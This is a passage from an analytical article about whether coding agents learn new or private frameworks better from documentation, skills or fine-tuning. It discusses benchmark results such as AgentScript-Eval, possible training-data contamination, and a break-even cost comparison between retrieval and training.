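| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | $0.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | $0.22 |

The second column adds the tasks that a model passed only with documentation, so the table can't show whether documentation did any harm. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, also a framework's test of its own product, lists similar scores for even newer models. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had passed all the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra had passed 97%.

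The gap between these scores and the results for 7-billion-parameter models is large, but the tests differ. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had failed without documentation, while Next.js uses the same tasks for every model. The newest models may also have trained on Next.js 16, which had been public for about a year. Their perfect scores without documentation may therefore reflect knowledge of this version rather than an ability to learn an unfamiliar framework from its manual.

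A private language avoids this problem. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested models on AgentScript, which the software company Salesforce uses for building customer-service chatbots and which is absent from public code collections. The work took place at Salesforce. It has 100 tasks, which ask a model to write a chatbot from a description, repair a broken one or improve a working one. A program passes only if the resulting chatbot behaves correctly in every test conversation. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 were:

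| Method | Tasks solved | Programs that compile | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no documentation | 25% | 38% | 9,900 |
| Agent, no documentation | 33% | 64% | 835,000 |
| Agent with three skills as plain text | 28% | 89% | 480,000 |
| Agent with a plugin of 40 skills | 14% | 86% | 389,000 |
| Agent with the same plugin, main skill rewritten | 37% | 98% | 440,000 |

GPT-5.5 solved 20% of the tasks with a single answer. No model in that condition wrote a working chatbot from scratch, so all the successes were repairs or improvements to an AgentScript program already in the prompt.

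The skills taught the agent to write valid AgentScript, but a program that compiles may still behave wrongly. Although agents could run the test conversations while they worked, the best one still failed 63 tasks. Of the 30 tasks that required a new chatbot, Opus solved five without skills and three with the rewritten plugin.

The last two rows are relevant to the size of the documentation. The rewrite cut the first file the agent read from 830 lines to 461 and split the rest into smaller files, but left the total at about 89,000 words. So the agent did better with the same amount of documentation when it could read less at a time. The effect was weaker for Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 16% with the original plugin, 23% with the rewritten plugin and 27% with the plain text.

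These models are no longer the newest, and Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 would probably do better. But Opus 4.8 solved 68% of the Next.js tasks without documentation and never more than 37% of these tasks, though the two sets of tests were designed differently. Strong models have nearly closed the gap on public frameworks, but there is no good evidence yet that they have closed it on private ones. None of these studies fine-tuned a large model, so they can't show whether training would still help.

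An experiment with newly written libraries is more encouraging. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a library and three others use it without internet access. With a library by Claude Fable 5.1, the other agents' programs passed 86% of the tests and were about as simple as programs written with an established human-made library for the same purpose (62.7 versus 61.5 out of 100). So the agents could use a library that no model had trained on. However, agents also passed 86% of the tests with no library, and most of the new libraries resembled the established ones, so a library with unfamiliar ideas would be a harder test.

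### Paying once or paying every time

Fine-tuning costs a large amount at each release, while retrieval costs a little on every request. If training costs $F$, retrieval adds $T$ tokens to each request, and a token costs $p$, the two cost the same after

$$N = \frac{F}{pT}$$

requests. For a rough example, generating and training on PriCoder's data took Qwen about 121 hours of graphics-processor time. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $363.

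*DeltaSelect* (2026) gives the August 2026 prices of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, as $0.20 per million new input tokens and $0.02 per million cached tokens, which the service has recently processed and can reuse. Five retrieved passages of 700 tokens each cost $0.0007 per request, so retrieval is cheaper than fine-tuning for the first 519,000 requests after each release. Putting a whole manual of 100,000 tokens in every prompt costs about $0.02 per request without caching, so it is cheaper than fine-tuning for only about the first 18,000 requests. With caching, it is cheaper for about the first 180,000.

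Few companies send that many requests about one library between releases, so cost alone rarely justifies training. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running a fine-tuned model on the company's own hardware and the staff time to check each new version for forgetting. But it compares Luna with a much smaller model. A company that already runs a small model, for example because its code must stay on its own computers, would save more by shortening the prompts.

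Agents call the model many times per task, so the 3,500 tokens of documentation might go through it fifty times, at a total cost of about $0.004 with caching. Documentation can also save money by preventing failed attempts. In AgentScript-Eval, the plain-text skills cut the tokens Opus used by 43%, although Opus also solved slightly fewer tasks. Those token counts probably include text the agent read, which is much cheaper than text it writes. The paper describes them as output only, but writing 835,000 tokens within its 15-minute limit would mean over 900 per second.

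Google reports that a skill combined with a documentation search tool reduced the tokens per correct answer by 63%. If the success rate without help was 28%, as in Google's earlier test, the reduction came from having far fewer wrong answers, and each attempt used about 26% more tokens.

A company has to update its material at each release, whichever method it uses. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested four agents on 80 tasks where a new version of a skill had added a rule, such as a command to run. Agents with the new version took the required action 23 percentage points more often than agents with the old one. Old skills could also refer to files that no longer existed. Next.js reduces this risk by including each version's documentation in its package. It also now generates an AGENTS.md file with a warning to agents that the framework's functions and conventions "may all differ from your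 training data". If version 2 of `tidelog` renames `freq` to `every`, its developers can correct the manual in the same release. A company with a fine-tuned model would have to generate new examples, train again and check that the model no longer writes `freq`.
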